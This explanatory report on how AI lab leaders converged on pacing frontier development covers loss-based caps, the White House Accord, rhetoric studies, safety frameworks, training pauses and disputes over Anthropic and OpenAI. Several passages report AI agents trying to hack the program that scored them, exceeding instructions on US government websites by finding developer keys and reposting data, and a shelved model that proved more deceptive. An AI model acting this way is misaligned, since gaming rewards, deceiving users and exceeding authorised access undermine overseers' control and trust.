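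Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the measure Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023. Labs keep finding ways to get more intelligence from the same number of chips, which perplexity would reflect but a cap on computing power would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

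The published scores also support Amodei's claim that progress has sped up. METR used OpenAI's data to calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artifact of the company's measurement method, and OpenAI admitted that it had used only a small amount of test data.

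Comparing labs is harder. Models predict "tokens", chunks of text whose size varies between models. Suppose a second model splits the same four words into two longer tokens and also needs six bits to store them. Its perplexity is 8, although it predicted the text equally well. Researchers can correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens, but they also need to test every model on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' scores fall but not the scores themselves.

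### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The most serious is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Kaplan's figures appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), alongside each model's score on an index of general capability:

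| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against training any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. According to thezvi, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 at GPT-4's level would hardly have slowed OpenAI until this year.

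Kaplan also argued that a lab can change its loss by adjusting how it trains a model or sets up the test. His last objection was that a cap on loss would push labs to spend more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face suggests why. Reinforcement learning rewards models for earning high scores, and the agents in that attack tried to hack the program that scored them.

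Pachocki had already answered part of this. By Kaplan's own account, Pachocki wanted the common limits to rest on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to combine general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed public measures of that speedup, of how well people oversee AI agents, and of how a lab divides its computing power. The two companies therefore disagree mainly about how much weight a limit should give to loss.

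Both companies also gave up some secrecy by publishing their curves, which show competitors how fast they are progressing. That makes this exchange a more credible sign of agreement than the replies of September 12. But neither company has proposed a figure at which it would stop, which is the hardest part of an agreement.

### The White House Accord

Altman presented OpenAI's data as a contribution to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29. He said the labs had agreed in it to establish safety standards and best practices. Amodei wrote that the Accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

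Its signatories include Meta, although Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

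*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. The Accord is therefore not specifically about AI far beyond human ability, and it agrees less with Altman and Brockman than its title suggests.

Hiring an auditor does not oblige a company to slow down, but it can help people who want pacing, since any later limit would need somebody inside the company to check it. For now, all the leaders who signed agree on outside checks, but only some agree that the checks should ever hold back a model.

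The US government can do more. Parekh writes that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Amodei wants a law defining when it may act. Without one, the companies' limits depend on their own restraint and on whatever an administration decides at the time.

In the table, a year in brackets marks a position a leader took before the September essay, and a dash means no notable position.

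| Leader | What is limited | Who enforces it | How outsiders verify it | What happens with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Speed of capability growth, with a separate limit on self-improvement | Companies at first, then a federal law that states can exceed | Embedded evaluators, tests and audits | Cooperation on safety, with chip export controls kept in place |
| Altman and Brockman | How capable superintelligence becomes relative to people | Nobody named | Proof of safeguards before each threshold; perplexity; embedded evaluators | Altman asked the UN Security Council for standards that countries share |
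| Musk | Agreed with Amodei | A regulator able to pause every company (2017) | A public body with "insight and then oversight" (2018) | — |
| Hassabis | Agreed with Amodei | International standards (2026) | A scientific panel, perhaps inspections later (2023) | — |
| Zuckerberg | Nothing industry-wide unless self-improving AI shows harmful behaviour | Each lab, under pressure from customers and liability | Evaluators that each lab hires; outside auditors under the Accord | Falling behind is a bigger security problem than any single issue in AI's development (2026) |

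## What do systematic studies of their statements find?

Hand-picked quotations from leaders can support almost any trend. Altman, for example, can look alarmed or calm depending on the year quoted. Researchers can limit this problem by deciding in advance which texts to include and how to score them. Several have tried, but only one scored texts by rival leaders at more than one date, and he stopped collecting them in March 2025.

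### A score for faith in technology

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, measured excessive trust in technology among executives and investors. The "doctrine" consists of treating social problems as technical ones, looking for a single fix, assuming technology is always the best tool, and expecting almost magical results from it.

His initial list of 19 people consisted of executives of the leading generative AI companies and of Nvidia, partners at venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Zuckerberg and Musk. He then searched for their blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words from 2017 onwards, and found 32. He chose two texts by each of the seven authors who had written most on the subject. Four of them, Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Suleyman, run AI companies, and the other three, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and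 Hemant Taneja, invest in them. Hassabis and Musk had published nothing eligible, since they mostly speak in interviews and short posts.

Pérez-Urbina labelled the texts sentence by sentence. A sentence adds to a text's "pro" total if it expresses faith in technology, or if it answers a worry about AI with a technical fix or a dismissal. It adds to the "anti" total if it contradicts that faith, admits a risk, or proposes a remedy that is not mainly technical, such as a law. The most forceful labels count double, and he adjusts the totals for the length of the text. The two totals give two scores:

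- Adherence = pro − anti
- Balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

An adherence score above zero means the text leans towards faith in technology. Balance scores range from 0, for a completely one-sided text, to 0.5, for an even one.

His own example is a 2,000-word text in which six sentences present technology as the driver of progress, a label that counts double, and four put efficiency first, a label that counts once. That is three and two sentences per 1,000 words, which score 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If the text's responses to worries about AI add 2 points, the pro total is 10. If contradictions of the faith score 1 point and cautious responses score 4, the anti total is 5. Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. The text favours technology but argues for it in a moderately balanced way.

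### Rising scores and a wider spread

Five of the seven authors scored higher on adherence in their later text, and four of those five also became less balanced. Suleyman was the only one whose score fell after the release of ChatGPT. Both of Taneja's texts predate ChatGPT, so the five whose scores rose must be the others.

| Author | First text | Second text | Time between | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
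| Altman | *Washington Post* article, July 2024 | "The Intelligence Age", September 2024 | 2 months | Rose |
| Amodei | Remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, November 2023 | "Machines of Loving Grace", October 2024 | 11 months | Rose |
| Pichai | *Financial Times* article, January 2020 | Blog post on the Paris AI summit, February 2025 | 5 years | Rose |
| Suleyman | Book chapter, September 2023 | *Foreign Affairs* article, January 2024 | 4 months | Fell |
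| Andreessen | "Why AI Will Save the World", June 2023 | "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", October 2023 | 4 months | Rose |
| Khosla | Blog post, September 2017 | Essay, September 2024 | 7 years | Rose |
| Taneja | Book chapter, March 2018 | Book chapter, January 2022 | Almost 4 years | Did not rise |

The time between an author's texts varies from two months to seven years, so "higher over time" means very different things for different authors. Altman wrote his two texts close together, one for a newspaper about rivalry with authoritarian states and the other for his own website about prosperity. Pérez-Urbina warns that a difference between such texts may reflect the audience rather than a change of belief. The study also begins too late to capture Altman's main shift, because his warnings about superhuman machines date from 2015. Pichai's texts are the best evidence of a real change, because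 both are about AI policy and he wrote them five years apart.

Amodei's 2023 text was an outlier, strongly "anti" and one-sided. It was a speech about safety rules at Britain's AI safety summit, so a low score was almost guaranteed. His 2024 essay was about what AI could do for people if all went well. His score probably rose more because the topic changed than because his views did, and his 2026 essay on AI's dangers might well have brought it down again.

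Pérez-Urbina also found that the group had polarised. The four texts with the highest adherence and the two with the lowest all appeared after ChatGPT's release, but so did ten of the 14 texts overall. If the six extreme texts had fallen at random among the 14, all six would have been among those ten about 7% of the time. This is the best numerical evidence of divergence in these studies, and it is suggestive at most. One person did all the coding, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have chosen the same labels.

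The scoring also treats fear of technology and faith in it as opposites, though a leader can hold both. Suppose a leader writes one sentence admitting that AI could kill everyone and another proposing technical research to prevent it. The first adds 1 point to the anti total and the second adds 2 to the pro total, so the pair moves the text towards faith in technology. If the second sentence had proposed a regulator instead, the two would have added 3 points to the anti total. Two equally frightened leaders can therefore get very different scores because they prefer different remedies.

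The same difficulty affects his finding about how leaders respond to risk. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted some risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in technology's favour. Andreessen admitted none in his manifesto. Pérez-Urbina considers the pattern insidious because it leads readers to see more technology as the natural answer to technology's harms. That is a reasonable complaint for unemployment or unfair lending, but misalignment is partly an engineering problem, so someone who sincerely fears it would propose engineering work too.

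He also reads too much into signatures, treating 18 of the 19 people as having rejected the then-dominant concern with safety because they did not sign the March 2023 pause letter. But at least five of the 18 (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman and Microsoft's Kevin Scott) signed the extinction statement two months later.

### Two essays with the same structure

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two of the same texts, "The Intelligence Age" and "Machines of Loving Grace", and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He identified four moves that Altman and Amodei share:

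- They deny being prophets and then prophesy.
- They present the arrival of AGI as the next step in human history.
- They admit risks inside a hopeful story.
- They imply that companies like theirs are indispensable, without presenting them as businesses with something to sell.

Because rivals have good reason to sound different, Barkett argues that the resemblance comes at least partly from the position the two companies occupy, and not only from their leaders' personalities. He accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may also play a part.

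Pérez-Urbina had put the essays in different groups. He scored Altman's as extremely favourable to technology and one-sided, and classed Amodei's as "benign techno-optimism", in which society has to steer technology towards good results. The two findings are compatible because Barkett looked for shared kinds of argument, while Pérez-Urbina counted how often each kind appeared, and essays can share kinds of argument but express very different amounts of doubt. Barkett's result supports convergence in how leaders justify their work. However, he studied only two essays, written within weeks of each other, so his result cannot show whether the leaders were less alike before.

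### How OpenAI's vocabulary changed

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, followed one company over almost ten years. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and reviewed 180 research publications, from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" count as one, and then counted how often each group appeared per year. These are some of the counts for the website:

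| Word group | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | To July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Governance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Mentions of safety and risk rose roughly tenfold between 2022 and 2024. At the pace of its first seven months, 2025 would have ended with about 550 mentions of safety and 340 of risk, slightly fewer than in 2024. Mentions of ethics never became common. Only 16 of the 424 articles contain the word in any form, compared with 31 of the 180 publications. Wilfley and her co-authors conclude that OpenAI folded ethics into a technical language of safety, which gives more weight to engineers and less to the communities that AI affects.

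The counts are not adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so if it published ten times as much text in 2024 as in 2022, mentions of "safety" would have risen tenfold with no change in emphasis. Comparing two words within the same year avoids this problem. In 2022 the website mentioned "alignment" almost as often as "safety", but by 2024 it mentioned "safety" about 17 times as often. The growth was therefore mostly in other kinds of safety, and Wilfley and colleagues found that the word had become associated with testing, compliance and committees.

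Words can also change meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, when it usually meant the rule a trained program uses to choose its next action. By 2023 it increasingly meant rules for people and companies. The 2019 peak for "safety" is also partly due to Safety Gym, a set of training environments that OpenAI released that year.

These are the company's words, not Altman's. In 2024, while OpenAI's website mentioned risk more than ever, Altman published an essay that named only one risk, disruption to jobs. A study of one company can't show whether rivals converged, but this one does show that a leader and his company can move in different directions at the same time.

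### Expert grades for how companies speak

The Future of Life Institute compares companies directly in its AI Safety Index. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the winter edition on December 2, 2025, which covered eight companies. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, added Mistral and used evidence up to June 3. For each company, the institute's staff gather blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements. They look at how often, how specifically and how prominently the company and its leaders discuss catastrophe, and describe the result in words.

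| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company and leaders warn regularly | Public warnings have sharpened |
| OpenAI | Warns sometimes; Altman slightly more optimistic than before | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Its leaders warn regularly; Google's do not | The same |
| Meta | Company and leaders rarely mention extreme risks | Historically muted, with growing emphasis on catastrophe |
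| xAI | Musk warns; the company does not | The same |
| DeepSeek | Researchers engage increasingly; Liang rarely speaks in public | Researchers engage a little more |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Leaders engage more than the company does | The same |
| Alibaba | Rarely mentions the subject | The same |
| Mistral | Not covered | Company rarely mentions it; Mensch dismisses it |

Meta moved the most, and towards its rivals, but part of the shift came from staff turnover. The institute deleted LeCun's remarks from Meta's entry because he had left, and added remarks by Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence lab. Wang's most alarming remark, about rogue actors engineering bioweapons, dates from before he joined. Meta had also expanded its written policy on catastrophic risks, which is a real change in the company's position. The quotations from Zuckerberg did not change.

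The letter grades are less useful for comparing leaders, because how leaders speak about extreme risk is only one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. Seven outside experts grade each company in the domains they review. Each reviewer chooses how to weight the indicators, and the institute averages the results and keeps individual grades confidential. Anthropic received a B+ in this domain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. xAI and Alibaba both received a D, although Musk has warned of extinction for over a decade and Alibaba's leaders hardly mention it.

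The institute also has a stake in the subject. It organised the 2023 pause letter. Two of the ten indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether its people signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. One of the seven reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement. These ties don't make the grades wrong, and the institute publishes its evidence, but a more sceptical panel would probably have graded Mistral less harshly.

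The clearest sign of convergence in the 2026 edition is in statements on pausing development rather than in the grades. By June, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. Each set the condition that several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms outsiders could verify. No company offered to go first, so the shared position required nothing of any of them until the others agreed.

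### The labs against other large companies

Differences between the labs look smaller beside most other big companies' silence on AI risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. They checked each company's documents for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk.

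Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no risk. Of 100 companies chosen at random from the next 900, about 65 acknowledged none. Each company in the random sample represents nine, so an estimated 32 + 65 × 9 = 617 of the largest 1,000, or 62%, acknowledged no risk. The margin of error gives a range of 54 to 70%.

The 13 makers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies acknowledged the most risks, an average of 8.1 compared with 2.9 across all 100. But they concentrated on familiar harms, with eleven mentioning discrimination and only two mentioning misalignment. None of the 100 companies acknowledged the danger of a race that sacrifices safety, or of AI concentrating power in a few hands.

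Zuckerberg warned about concentrated power in 2024, and Meta is in the sample, but the study missed his warning because Saeri and colleagues left out most interviews and speeches and relied mainly on annual reports and formal policies. Their sample also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed. The study therefore measures what companies put in official documents in early 2026, and it has no data on change over time. Even Zuckerberg, the most relaxed of the main Western lab leaders, has said more about catastrophic AI than most large companies have in those documents.

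### The questions nobody has coded

None of these researchers tracked the same leaders' estimates of extinction risk, forecasts of AGI and positions on regulation over time. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) comes closest on forecasts. It compares Legg's estimate from 2011 with remarks by Altman and Hassabis from 2025, and links shifting timelines to funding cycles and competition. But comparing different people in different years can't show that anyone's timeline shifted.

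The studies' evidence on what leaders say also ends in June 2026, so it leaves out the replies to Amodei's September essay, the November proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of Altman's return to talking about catastrophe.

A better study would assess each leader's statements on the same questions every year and include interviews, where Hassabis and Musk do most of their talking, but that is far more text than one person can label. Pérez-Urbina hopes to build an AI tool that scores writing, audio and video, and the results from Saeri's team suggest that such a tool could work. In judging whether passages acknowledged any AI risk, the team's language model agreed with human coders more closely than the coders agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, and agreement between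 coders ranged from 0.43 to 0.72.

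## Have the companies acted on their leaders' warnings?

OpenAI's website mentioned safety more often in 2024 than in any earlier year, yet that May the company closed the team it had created to keep superintelligence under control. The time, money or freedom to act that companies gave up because of their leaders' warnings is better evidence than how often they mention safety. Until 2026 they gave up little. Since then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each delayed something they wanted to build or sell, though most of the delays were short and each company decided for itself when to stop and resume.

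### OpenAI's two early promises

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

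That promise may already apply. In January 2026 Amodei forecast that AI would be better than people at everything within about two years, and Anthropic is one of the companies best placed to build it. OpenAI has kept competing. It could argue that the promise doesn't yet apply, because it decides which rivals count as safety-conscious and how likely they are to succeed. It could also cite Brockman's September 2026 claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, since no rival could then get there first.

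OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to combining in November 2023. Reuters reported at the time that the OpenAI directors who had just dismissed Altman had approached Amodei about replacing him and merging the companies. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. The directors acted because they had lost confidence in Altman, not because Anthropic was ahead.

OpenAI's second promise was easier to check. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", so if its computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never got the promised amount, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and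 Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups, ten months after it had set up the team.

### Safety frameworks and their exceptions

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it needs before training or releasing more capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into levels of danger, an idea borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle pathogens. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model was about to reach a level for which its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published its own framework that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025.

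Amodei calls his theory of why rivals copy such practices the "Race to the Top". In his November 2026 essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks fits his theory, although governments also deserve credit for asking companies for them at the 2024 Seoul summit.

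A promise to pause constrains a company only once its models outrun its safeguards. As that became more likely, the companies loosened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Google's 2025 framework, the company's safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise of regular public reports on risk. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping training while competitors pushed ahead would help nobody. The company argued that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace.

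This is a serious argument, and Musk had made a version of it in 2017. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. By 2026, keeping the commitment was closer to requiring a sacrifice. Anthropic could reply that it had hoped its example would lead rivals or governments to make similar promises binding, and that after more than two years they had not. The companies' frameworks had become more alike, partly because Anthropic had loosened the strictest one.

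### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has been less careful in releasing models than Hassabis's language suggests. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and it published the safety report only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at Seoul. Google said it was honouring them and had tested the model thoroughly. A month later, it added to its framework the danger that a model might resist being corrected or shut down.

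Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Google had not announced a pause by September 2, when Anthropic became the second leading lab to reveal that it had paused training. Google may not have had a comparable incident, or it may have disclosed less.

Musk's record is easier to criticise. He signed the 2023 pause letter just after incorporating X.AI. Its first model, Grok-1, came out that November and was weaker than GPT-4 on xAI's own benchmarks, so he did not break the letter's terms. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without a safety report. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a report the following month.

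### The delays of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies stopped work they had planned. Meta had already delayed a product, but Zuckerberg drew attention to it only when arguing against a coordinated slowdown.

| Company | When | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Before mid-September 2026 | Release of the Muse agent | Several months | Work on safety and security |
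| OpenAI | Summer 2026 | Some training of its most advanced models | Two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face by its agents |
| Anthropic | Summer 2026 | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, one during a British government test |
| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | Training of its latest models | Until it had more safeguards | Agents' behaviour on US government websites |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November | Poor results in alignment tests |
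| Anthropic | November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Higher standard of security and alignment |

OpenAI's first pause also moved resources towards safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company added monitoring that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and stops the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had built a similar tool and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. This was a real expense, because those engineers would otherwise have been building products, and it began before the summer's incidents.

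Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses "a good first step". He told Nolan that the industry needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

OpenAI's second pause came hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that some agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. No secrets leaked. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, which suggests it now regards short stops as a normal part of training.

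Days later, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to a Reuters report on an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a month after GPT-6.1 had been due. Giving up a nearly finished model is expensive, but an agent that deceives its users is also hard to sell. The decision therefore supports Altman's claim to be putting safety first and, equally, Zuckerberg's argument that the market rewards alignment.

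By Zuckerberg's own reckoning, Meta also gave up a lot by delaying. He wrote in August that a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and he held Muse back for longer than that. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) quotes him as proud of the agent's "security foundations". But Muse was a personal assistant that would handle people's private affairs, and a security failure at launch could have ruined it. Delaying a product also does not stop a company from training its next model.

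### How much time do six weeks buy?

Anthropic's November training delay is the clearest case of a company acting without an incident to force it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic delayed the run alone, nine months after dropping its promise to pause alone. Outsiders could have held the company to that promise, but the delay was voluntary and ends when Anthropic is satisfied.

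Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on LessWrong, one asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose such a public deception. That seems reasonable, since Hubinger and Coxon were willing to criticise the company in September. Embedded evaluators could also check whether the delay was real.

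The delay seems to do little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled it and put the effect at a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, added that the model probably underestimates this effect slightly. The effect is much shorter than the 42-day delay because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Kaplan's figures show that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet improved while their pretraining loss hardly changed, so much progress can happen without new pretraining.

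Anthropic's second measure may matter more. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones. Four such models in turn would mean 56 days of waiting, but the delay to research would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that the waits, if Anthropic kept them up throughout, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the same forecasting model, so the two estimates are not independent. Both are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing, and Anthropic has adopted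 the wait only as an experiment.

These forecasts estimate how much later dangerous AI arrives. They do not cover whether six weeks of security work makes the next model harder to steal, which was one of the delay's two main purposes. They also leave out the delay's cost to Anthropic, which could have been high even if the delay hardly slowed the field.

Shareholders did not appear to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had listed at $83 a share, valuing it at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. The day's rise of $14.57 a share therefore added roughly $260 billion to its value. Other news may have caused much of the rise, but the price would probably have fallen if investors had thought the delay would seriously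 weaken Anthropic.

Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which directly costs it sales. Amodei wrote that its embedded evaluators have started work. Under the plan, such evaluators have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is a risk for Anthropic because the evaluators might find something embarrassing, and it can't fire them for speaking out.

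### Two decisions about going public

Going public raises money for chips, but it also adds shareholders who may object when a company slows down. In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year. He told *Fortune* that the recent trouble over safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He wanted the company to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

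But *The New York Times* had reported in June, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, that OpenAI was already leaning towards listing in 2027. A major consideration then was SpaceX's listing, after which the shares jumped and quickly tumbled. The war with Iran had also unsettled markets. Altman may have been giving a new reason for a decision he had nearly made. Safety is still a credible reason for not changing course, and the cost of waiting turned out to be large, because investors were eager to buy when Anthropic listed ten weeks later.

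Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering ever, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The timing of the offering had attracted suspicion since the spring. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company's June report on recursive self-improvement, which it described as a call to slow or pause, came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a listing.

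Amodei and Anthropic's six other co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). They would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. If they carry it out, the pledge will be one of the most expensive acts by any lab's leaders. It greatly weakens the charge that they exaggerate the danger to enrich themselves, but people can want to win the race for reasons other than money.

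### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

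Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety, and the company can be entitled to enforce the rule and still frighten other staff by doing so. OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, for an alleged leak. He said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

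The 2026 case was all the more damaging because it came four weeks after Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. Evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, so the promise is worth less if employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator in the wrong way.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The same nonprofit was behind the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. The statement ends with a call to reject Anthropic's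 "reckless attempt to amass power". By November 24 it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

The signatories disagree about much else. They include Gary Marcus, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. As in 2023, a short text attracted people with opposite goals. Nate Soares, whose institute wants to halt the race to superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories have a stake in the outcome. Hendrycks has advised xAI, which another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, depends on open models that compete with Anthropic's.

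Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the Center's three main charges:

- Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to the public as a danger and to investors as an advantage. Amodei partly concedes this tension, since he wrote that leading the field helps him to pull rivals upward but "also accelerates the field". In October METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.
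- Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. This is correct, though "quietly", the word in the statement, is unfair to a company that explained the change to a news magazine.
- Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. It did seek weaker enforcement in California's SB 1047, but it also backed SB 53, opposed a ban on state laws and asked for a government veto over releases.

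In his essay twelve days later, Amodei defended the company's record, writing that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission. Mowshowitz answered that Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

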